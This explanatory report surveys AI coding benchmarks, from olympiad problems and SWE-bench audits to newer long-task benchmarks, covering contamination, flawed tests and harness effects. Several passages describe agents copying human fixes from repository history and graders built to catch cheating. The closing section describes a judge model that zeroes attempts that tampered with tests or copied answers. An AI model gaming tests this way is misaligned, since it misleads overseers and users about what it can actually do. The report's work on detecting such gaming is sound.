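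By November, far less computing was enough. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, tests them on 18 problems from three years of the IOI. Each model works in an ordinary coding harness without internet access. It can run its own tests but gets no feedback from the graders, and only its final program counts. In Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both have perfect scores. The 2026 problems came out after these models were trained, so contamination can't explain their full marks on that year's set.

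Gemini 4 Argon took 24 minutes and cost $5.31 per problem on average, while GPT-6 Astra took 32 minutes and cost $6.50. At its average speed, Gemini would finish an olympiad in about two and a half hours, working on one problem at a time. Students get ten hours, and the best of them scored 83% in 2026. Kimi K3 was much slower, averaging 4 hours 18 minutes per problem compared with the 100 minutes a contestant has, and scored 49%.

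A model's settings can affect its results as much as the choice of model. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on three IOI problems at medium reasoning effort, with one attempt and no revisions. The model beat the average contestant by 28.6 points on one problem. On the other two, it scored below average and earned less than half the gold medallists' points. Someone who asks a chatbot for one quick answer may therefore get much weaker results than those reported in contest headlines.

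### The hardest problems: LiveCodeBench Pro

Most new models can't compete live, so researchers also build benchmarks from past contests. This brings back the risk of contamination. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) notes that the original LiveCodeBench showed models doing better on old Leetcode and Codeforces problems, which they had partly memorised, than on new ones. LiveCodeBench dealt with this by testing models on problems published after they were trained.

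*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 584 harder problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, each captured before any solution appeared online. The problems are sorted by rating. A contestant whose rating equals a problem's rating has a 50% chance of solving it. Easy problems are rated up to 2,000, medium ones up to 3,000, and hard ones above that. With one attempt and no tools, OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. No other model solved a hard problem either.

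Few people would have scored above 0%, because more than 99.9% of contestants can't solve problems this hard. o4-mini-high's overall rating was 2,116, in the top 1.5% of human contestants, and the Elo formula gives someone at that level a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000. The result showed that models had not reached the level of the very best people, but not that they were worse than most competitors.

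To learn why the models failed, Zheng and colleagues, several of them olympiad medallists, also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model wrote cleaner code but more often had the wrong idea. Models did well on problems that combined known techniques and badly on those that depended on one insight. One such problem is a game on a row of red and blue cells. A contestant who works out the small cases by computer can notice a pattern that repeats every 34 cells, and the solution then takes fewer than 20 lines. On several types of problem like this, most models' ratings fell below 1,500. Zheng and colleagues concluded that high scores came largely from precise coding and the use of tools, "not superior reasoning".

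That conclusion no longer holds for the best systems. Dębiak describes the problems in AtCoder's algorithm finals as requiring a lot of thought but being fairly easy to code. In 2026, OpenAI's system solved two that none of the human finalists solved.

Newer models also score much higher on LiveCodeBench Pro itself. Ficek and colleagues report first-attempt scores across all difficulty levels of 83.8% for GLM 5.2 and 78.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, two open-weight models. GLM 5.2's overall score is slightly higher than o4-mini-high's score on the easy problems alone. Ficek and colleagues don't give separate results for the hard problems, but if these make up more than about a sixth of the set, GLM 5.2 must have solved some of them.

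### What contest problems leave out

A contest problem states exactly what the program must do, and the organisers have made sure that a solution exists. The competitor starts from an empty file, and nobody needs the program once the tests have run. A programmer fixing a fault in a billing system, by contrast, has to find the few lines that matter in code that other people wrote, and may have to ask the accounts department what the right amount would have been. Her fix must not break anything that depends on the old behaviour, and a colleague may have to change it again in two years.

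Better contest results don't always bring equal gains on work closer to a professional programmer's. OpenAI also tested its models on HackerRank Astra, which has 65 tasks that involve building features in projects with many files. From o1-preview to o1, the Codeforces rating rose by 415 points, from the 62nd percentile to the 89th, while the first-attempt score on Astra rose by only about 3%, to 63.9%. Even the Astra tasks come with clear instructions and automatic tests, which a programmer's own work may lack.

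The ranking of models can also differ between benchmarks. On Vals AI's IOI problems, GPT-6 Astra scores 100% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 91%. On Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, which covers slightly newer versions of both models, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra.

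## SWE-bench: how its scores rose and why they stopped being trusted

An agent working on SWE-bench has to repair a large program that other people wrote, which is closer to a professional programmer's job than solving a contest problem is. AI companies adopted the benchmark as their standard measure of progress in coding, and the best score rose from about 2% in October 2023 to 95% in June 2026. While the score was still rising, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the most widely used version, which it had helped create, and urged other companies to do the same.

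### How a task is built

Many open-source projects keep their code and a record of past changes in a repository on GitHub. Users report bugs or request features by opening an issue. Someone who has written a fix submits it as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to accept (merge) it or send it back.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into tasks. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran each pull request's new tests on the code before and after the fix. A pull request became a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

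The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the human fix or the tests. To pass, its change must make the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before. Half of the tasks have 51 or more tests of existing behaviour.

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that kernS, a function that turns text into a formula, crashed when given "(2*x)/(x-1)". The issue includes the code that causes the crash and the error message, which shows that the program used a variable called kern before giving it a value. The agent has to find the function, work out why the variable has no value in this case, and correct the code. The hidden test runs kernS on the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1), so any correction that makes the function work will pass. An agent that made kernS return 2x/(x − 1) every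 time would pass this test too, but it would probably fail SymPy's older ones.

Much of the work is finding the code to change. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, while on average the human fixes change 33 lines in fewer than two files.

### From 2% to 95%

In the 2023 paper, a search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote its change in one go without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. In almost half of the tasks, the search in one set-up found none of the files that the human fix had changed. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly those files, it solved only 4.8% of the tasks.

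By August 2024, the best agents solved 20% of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) argued that this figure understated their ability, because many of the tasks were unfair. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a setting called "copy" has no effect. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the hidden test checks for a warning that the setting is obsolete. The warning has to match wording that the project's developers settled on in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't read.

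OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

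GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. A larger share of easy tasks may explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones. The two scores imply that GPT-4o solved roughly 8% of the tasks the screening removed, so some of those were solvable.

| Date | Version | Model | Score |
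|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Full SWE-bench | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | Full SWE-bench | Best agents | 20% |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| Early 2025 | Verified | Claude 3.7 | 62.3% (70.2% with a custom harness) |
| August 2025 | Verified | Best reported | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Verified | Best reported | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
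| June 2026 | Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |

The Claude 3.7 scores come from Brand and Denain's review for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025). The software company Morph lists the Mythos Preview score, and DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the Fable 5 score that Anthropic reported.

Better harnesses explain some of the rise. Brand and Denain found that DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with their tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different harness. On an easier subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3%, depending on the harness.

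Most tasks in Verified are small. The developers who screened them estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. METR had engineers fix four of the issues labelled as under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The tasks also cover a narrow range of software, with nearly half coming from Django, a framework for building websites. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

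SWE-bench Verified has no human baseline either. Someone had already fixed each issue, but without having to guess what a hidden test would check. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks under the agents' conditions, so a score of 95% doesn't show how much better or worse agents are than people. The score also doesn't measure speed.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

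In early 2026, progress on Verified seemed to have stalled. The best score had risen by only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It published its findings on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to be so flawed that even the most capable person or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

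In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were so narrow that they rejected working solutions over details of how the agent had written them. In one of these tasks, from the Python code checker Pylint, the agent has to make a diagram tool show the types of a program's variables. The human fix happened to include a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests load that function by name, so a working solution without a function of that name fails before the tests can run.

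In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, covering behaviour that the description left out. For example, a SymPy pull request had fixed three issues with one function. The task describes only the third, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the issue described and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of Verified, and there may be more among the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit. Brand and Denain had estimated the share at 5% to 10%. They checked 40 of the tasks that none of the five top agents could solve and found 14 invalid.

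If all 82 tasks were impossible to solve from the description and the code, no score could exceed 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 95%, so it passed at least 57 of them. Some may have been unfair but still solvable, since an agent can occasionally guess a function's name from the way a project names its other functions. The model may also have known the answers from its training data.

OpenAI found strong evidence of such contamination in other models. An early sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task included the detail that Django had added the setting in about version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might remember that too, but nobody could use such knowledge when working on a company's private code.

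To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to get them to recall it. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for a Django fault that let usernames end in a line break, with the correct file and line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the code that a fix had removed. GPT-5 had access to the fixes while prompting, so OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts had not revealed too much. A model that can reproduce a fix when prompted this way doesn't necessarily use it when solving the task, but in the edit_only case GPT-5.2 did refer to what it recalled while working.

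Jimenez and colleagues had already checked for this risk by comparing models' performance on issues from before and after 2023. They found little difference for most models, which they took as a good sign. When OpenAI released Verified, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably encountered the tasks. By 2026, it concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on. It stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

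### SWE-Bench Pro

Benchmark designers can limit contamination by using new tasks or keeping tasks private. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, which keeps adding recent issues. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists it at 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, compared with 12 repositories for the original. Software builds and checks these tasks without human help, which makes updates easy. But human reviewers had rejected two thirds of the original tasks they looked at, and new issues can also come with unfair tests.

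Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, relied on privacy and the law. Their benchmark, built at the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Tasks and results published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Private, to check later for overfitting |
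| Commercial | 276 | 18 repositories bought from start-ups | Only results published |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. The licences are a weaker safeguard than secrecy, because anyone can download the code.

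SWE-bench Pro was also meant to be harder than SWE-bench Verified, in which 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Pro leaves out tasks that need changes of ten lines or fewer, and its human-written fixes average 107 lines across four files. Some of its tasks could take a professional hours or days.

To make the tests fair, people rewrote each task description, added a list of requirements, and named any new functions that the tests use. This makes the task less like real work, where programmers often have to settle such details themselves. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark, gives one Pro task as an example of over-specification. The instructions for that task, which is to add Google Books as a source of book data to a library website, are 6,008 characters long and mention about 39 names from the code.

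Models did much worse on the start-ups' code. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public set and 15.7% of the commercial set, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Contamination could explain part of the gap, since the private code is unlikely to have been in the training data. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code, but comparing the two sets isn't enough to separate these explanations.

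### The audit of Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for five months, then withdrew the recommendation in a July 2026 post, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. According to the post, the best score on the benchmark's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

This time, OpenAI first used software to check the instructions, the tests and models' past attempts, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents inspected each task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all the public tasks. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the overall share at about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so both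 counts would miss any broken ones among them.

There were four kinds of problems. Some tests were too strict about implementation, and some descriptions left out things the tests required, as in Verified. Other descriptions were misleading, and some tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this last problem as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

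Weak tests push scores up and the other three problems push them down, so no fixed adjustment can correct a score. Fable 5 passed 587 tasks on Pro, or 80.3%. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, and the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests were the main problem in about 69 tasks, so Fable 5 passed at least 36 others even though the description was missing something or the tests were too strict. It may have guessed well or remembered the answers, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

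OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 in June, The Decoder reported a score of 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, almost 22 points below Fable 5. But others had reached similar conclusions before OpenAI. In May, the company Datacurve found that Pro's tests misgraded about a third of the attempts it sampled, according to the website Noqta. Datacurve was launching its own benchmark at the time, and its study covered only 30 Pro tasks and relied on a language model to judge whether each solution worked. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models but doesn't sell them, had also dropped Pro.

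Artificial Analysis had a different reason. It found that some models copied solutions from a project's record of past changes, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. Some test environments still contained changes made after the issue, including the human fix. Evaluators have since removed this later history. Epoch AI describes doing so, and also cutting off network access, in *SWE-bench Verified*, the page on its own runs of that benchmark. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a similar change to Pro's official environment.

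### A common harness and the companies' own

Scale AI runs every model in the same harness, with the same prompt and a limit of 50 turns. Companies announcing a new model usually choose their own set-up. The table shows both kinds of result on Pro's public set. The April scores are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

| Model | Score on Pro | Source of the score |
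|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | Scale AI's harness |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% | Scale AI's harness |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | Announcement, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | Announcement, April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | Announcement, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | Announcement, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | Announcement, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | Announcement, June 2026 |
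| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | Announcement, June 2026 |

Morph warns that Scale AI's scores run well below those from companies' own harnesses. The later models are also better, so the gap between the top two rows and the rest reflects both the harness and the model. DeepSeek scored 33% on Verified in one harness and 57.6% in another, which suggests that the harness alone can make a large difference.

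Settings also account for some of the rise that OpenAI described. OpenAI's figures start at 23.3%, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both released before Pro, score 41.8% and 42.7% in a later version of the paper by Deng and colleagues. About a third of the 57-point rise can therefore be explained without better models.

Testing every model with a common harness makes their scores easier to compare, but it can put some models at a disadvantage. Brand and Denain found that certain models often failed tasks because they could not call the tools they had been given. A score from a company's own harness may better reflect what paying customers can get, if they can use the same harness.

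### Publishing an audit trail

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With each score, publishers would report how people had reviewed the benchmark and what they had removed. They would also list any names or other details that the tests require but the task doesn't mention, and say what they had done to prevent leaks and how much uncertainty remained. If part of the benchmark was cleaner than the rest, they would give a second score for that part.

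Ganhotra mainly argues that people make expensive decisions based on these numbers. He imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director never learns that the model may have trained on some of the solutions, or that the benchmark's sponsor has abandoned it. Companies often know about such problems. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 still included its Pro score, with a note beside it about evidence of memorisation.

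Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check at all. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what the tasks were or how it had vetted them. He also criticises OpenAI for publishing the conclusions of its two audits but no verdicts on individual tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had released all its reviewers' labels, so anyone could recalculate a score without the tasks they doubted.

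The proposal becomes riskier as more detail is published. A public list of the function names that hidden tests look for would sooner or later end up in training data, and future models could then pass those tests without working anything out. Publishing only totals and the score on the cleaner part would avoid this, but outsiders would have to trust the publisher's count. Another option is to add the missing names to the task descriptions, as Deng and colleagues tried to do for Pro.

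### What a flawed benchmark can still measure

A benchmark can give every model the wrong score and still rank the models correctly if its flaws affect them all about equally. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) tested this on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded tasks. In 25 of them, a test depended on a name or file location that the agent could not work out. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. When Ding removed the affected tests, the ranking held up, although the flaws had favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names.

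Contamination could distort a ranking more, because one company's model may have trained on more of the solutions than another's. When Anthropic left out every problem in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version that showed signs of memorisation, its Claude Opus 4.7 still led Opus 4.6. This supports comparisons between successive models from one company, which probably have similar training data, but it is weaker evidence for comparisons between companies. In June, though, Fable 5 also led Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on FrontierCode, a harder benchmark where it scored only 29.3%.

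Small score differences mean little. On Verified, the 1.1-point gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 is five or six tasks out of 500, and Morph advises treating gaps of less than about one point as noise.

Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. The contamination that OpenAI later found makes such scores weaker evidence that models can do this in unfamiliar code, and maintainers might still send back a change that passes the tests.

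Companies have started to replace Verified and Pro with other benchmarks. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still had a section on Verified and Pro. In November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compared eight models on five coding benchmarks, none of which was Verified or Pro.

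## Harder benchmarks: long tasks, unfamiliar code and new programs

SWE-bench's tasks and tests come from work that programmers had already published, which led to contamination and unfair tests. To avoid these problems, some newer benchmarks use new tasks and graders written by hired engineers. Others have agents rebuild a whole program from its behaviour, so that the original program's output shows what is correct. Both kinds of task usually need much more code than a SWE-bench fix.

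The table shows five of these benchmarks and the best score reported for each. The percentages measure different things, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a harder benchmark.

| Benchmark | Size | Task | Score | Best result (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 tasks | Add features to existing projects | Share of attempts that pass | 72.3%, with four models within a point (October) |
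| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 tasks | Make large changes to existing projects | Average credit | 67.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 (October) |
| ProgramBench | 200 programs | Rebuild a program | Share of programs passing 95% of their tests | 3%, Claude Opus 4.7 (mid-2026) |
| MirrorCode | 25 programs | Rebuild a program | Share of tasks with every test passed | 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 (July) |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 tasks | Carry out large engineering and research projects | Average credit | 57%, Claude Fable 5.1 (September) |

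### New changes to existing projects

DeepSWE comes from Datacurve, the company that had found fault with SWE-bench Pro's tests. Its 113 tasks involve adding new features to 91 open-source projects, and Epoch AI notes that nobody has submitted the solutions to those projects. In one task, the agent extends the programming language ABS so that value[start:end:step] works on lists and text, which lets a programmer take every second item, for example. Hand-written tests check how the feature behaves, however the agent implemented it. The solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

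When that article appeared in mid-2026, GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE with 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 was second with 58%. By early October, four newer models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5) scored between 71.4% and 72.3%. These scores were too close together to rank the four models, even though more than a quarter of their attempts still failed. Artificial Analysis dropped DeepSWE from its Coding Agent Index that month, having added it only in June.

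*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, by Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), presents a benchmark they built at Toptal, a company with a network of freelance engineers. The same four models scored between 32.5% and 67.3% on it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, third on DeepSWE, came sixth of seven. The two benchmarks differ in tasks, harness and grading, so it isn't clear which of these caused the change.

For each ExpertCrowd-SWE task, an engineer who knows the project well wrote a ticket, which is a short request for a change, and a solution. The median ticket has 148 words, and the median solution changes 471 lines. The agent works offline, can't see the project's later history and has up to 1,000 steps. The 100 tasks cover 87 projects and 11 languages. Vrdoljak and colleagues keep 76 of them private to limit contamination. They also picked the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the scores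 probably understate how well agents would do on ordinary tickets.

### How ExpertCrowd-SWE grades a change

Most of SWE-bench's successors still grade each task as pass or fail, but ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit. Each task has a list of checks with weights that add up to 1, and most of the checks use the changed software through its public interface. Two further rules cover faults that would make a maintainer reject the change. A change that fails a "blocker" can't score above a cap, such as 0.6, and one that fails a "gate" scores zero.

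In an invented example, an agent must make a job queue retry failed jobs. The grader gives 0.4 for rerunning a failed job, 0.3 for waiting longer before each new try, 0.2 for remembering the retries after a restart, and 0.1 for logging them. Remembering the retries is a blocker with a cap of 0.6, and a gate forbids changes to the project's own tests. An agent that gets everything right except the restart earns 0.8, which the cap lowers to 0.6. If it also edits the project's tests, it gets 0. A solution that only reruns failed jobs gets 0.4, which is already below the cap.

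Each task's grader must pass several tests before the task enters the benchmark. It must give full marks to the engineer's solution, and zero to both the untouched code and a change that only adds a comment. For 42 tasks, the grader must also give low scores to lazy or do-nothing solutions. For 30 tasks (the groups overlap), it must fail cheating solutions, such as code that recognises the test inputs. To catch graders that are too strict, 35 tasks have alternative correct solutions that must pass. The other 65 tasks lack this check, and an independent audit of the graders is planned but not yet done.

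About one run in ten lost credit because of a blocker or gate. The clearest case is a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a job-queue library. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%.

### Rebuilding whole programs

In ProgramBench and MirrorCode, the agent can run a finished program but can't read its source code. It has to write a new program that behaves the same way, so it must plan the structure of the whole program itself, which fixing a bug rarely requires.

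Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard built ProgramBench from 200 programs. The easiest include entr, which runs a command whenever a file changes, and the hardest include ffmpeg, which processes audio and video. By mid-2026, no model had rebuilt any of them well enough to pass all the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for six programs (3%). Newer models may do much better.

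MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, asks agents to rebuild 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and compression tools. The agent gets the program's documentation and some example tests, and its version must reproduce the original's output exactly. About a third of the tests are hidden, so a stored list of answers would fail. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of the gotree toolkit doesn't count. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a rare case in a command that edits dates, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*.

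The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at MirrorCode's launch, 56%, and that no model could solve the hardest tasks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool.

So the same model scored 56% on one rebuilding benchmark and 3% on the other. The choice of programs probably explains part of the gap. MirrorCode's agents can also run their code against the visible tests any number of times, which shows them where their output is wrong.

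Of these benchmarks, MirrorCode comes closest to a comparison with people, because Epoch AI has estimated how long its tasks would take an engineer without AI. It believes the most complex programs would take months. But nobody has timed an engineer on them, and even for gotree its highest estimate is more than eight times its lowest. The models have probably also seen the original code in training, an advantage most engineers wouldn't have. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs the models showed no sign of remembering. They also failed on others the models seemed to remember. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have helped but didn't dominate the results.

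### Varied and very long tasks

Terminal-Bench covers technical work that an agent does by typing commands into a terminal, including machine learning, scientific computing, security and system administration. Version 4.0 replaced an older set of 89 tasks with harder ones in September 2026, and version 4.1 has 66 tasks. Task names include "live-database-cutover", "vf2-speedup-networkx" and "satb-audio-transcription", which suggest moving a database while people are using it, speeding up a graph-matching routine and writing down the notes of a choir recording. Artificial Analysis sets a time limit, and each attempt is graded pass or fail by a set of tests. Terminal-Bench makes up a third of the Coding Agent Index.

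FrontierSWE has the longest time limit of the benchmarks that cover more than programming. Agents get up to 20 hours for each of its 34 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. One task is to rewrite git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, in the language Zig. Others are to decode speech from brain recordings and to train a weather-forecasting model. Each attempt is scored from 0 to 100%, and the overall score averages five attempts per task. On 1 September, AnotherWrapper's *FrontierSWE v2* listed scores for only two models, and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 57%.

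### Average scores and reliability

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose two agents try ten tasks five times each. Agent A solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. Agent B solves each task in three of the five runs. Both average 60%, but a user can safely hand over six tasks to A and none to B. If someone can check the results and keep a good one, though, B can do all ten tasks, while A can still do only six.

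The leading models on ExpertCrowd-SWE differ in this way too, but less sharply. In this table, "solved" means the task earned full credit, and time is the median per run, including grading.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks solved at least once in five runs | Tasks solved in all five runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 | 80 min |
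| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 | 36 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 | 56 min |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 | 40 min |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 | 100 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 | 51 min |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 | 69 min |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, but it fully solved a task in about one run out of four, and much of the rest of its score is credit for incomplete work. Claude had more tasks that it solved in at least one of five runs, while GPT-6 Astra had more that it solved in all five. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. On the hardest task, which involves a compiler called CirC, all seven models averaged below 3%.

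Repeating the runs also shows how much of a score is luck. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that variation between runs adds at most 1.9 points of uncertainty to a model's average. The choice of tasks adds more, since a different but equally reasonable set of 100 could move a score by 3.3 to 5.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is therefore not statistically significant.

The table has no results for people. The engineers' own solutions show that a person can do every task, but each engineer already knew the project, and the paper includes no completion times for them. An engineer seeing the code for the first time might also miss some of the checks.

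### Harness, budget and attempts

Changing the harness can change a model's score by several points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in Scale AI's harness, and between 49.8% and 51.8% when Augment Code ran it in Claude Code, Cursor and its own tool, Auggie. Future AGI, which collected these figures, notes that Scale AI has since moved newer models to a different harness, so even scores from one leaderboard may not be comparable. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (June 2026) argues that the harness and other parts of the set-up can each matter as much as a new generation of the model.

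The largest measured effect of changing the harness comes from outside programming. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar puzzle games in the standard harness, which lets it keep notes as it goes. It scored 99.9% in a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. Long coding tasks may benefit in the same way, since the agent has to remember what it has already worked out.

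The effect wasn't visible when the research institute imec tried three harnesses with two models on coding tasks. Every combination solved between 44% and 53% of the tasks. But the differences came to only two or three tasks, so the test was probably too small to detect a gap like the one on SWE-bench Pro.

On long tasks, a spending limit can matter more than the harness. Epoch AI says that many benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per attempt. A $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run at about 4% of its total cost. MirrorCode's leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The seven-day limit would still have cut short the 19-day run from the launch tests, which had no time limit.

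The treatment of runs that hit a limit can also decide who comes first. On DeepSWE, an agent that runs out of time has failed. Vrdoljak and colleagues instead discarded runs that reached the limit on steps or output and ran them again, which happened 27 times with Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If all of these had counted as zeros, Claude Opus 5.5 would have averaged about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini would have dropped from 40% to 36%. (Some of the discarded runs might have earned partial credit, so these are lower bounds.)

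Extra attempts help some models more than others. If only each model's best run out of five counted on every ExpertCrowd-SWE task, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 80.9%, GPT-6 Astra 71.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 66.7%. Fable would gain the most, 20 points, because its runs vary the most.

### Catching reward hacking

Agents can pass a test by finding the answer instead of working it out, especially when they have internet access. On Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis has a second agent review every attempt that passes. This judge, Claude Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code, reads every command the first agent ran and every response it got, along with the task, the tests and the reference solution. An attempt scores zero if the judge finds that the agent tampered with the tests or the grading, copied the reference solution, got the answer from an outside source, or submitted a value it had never computed.

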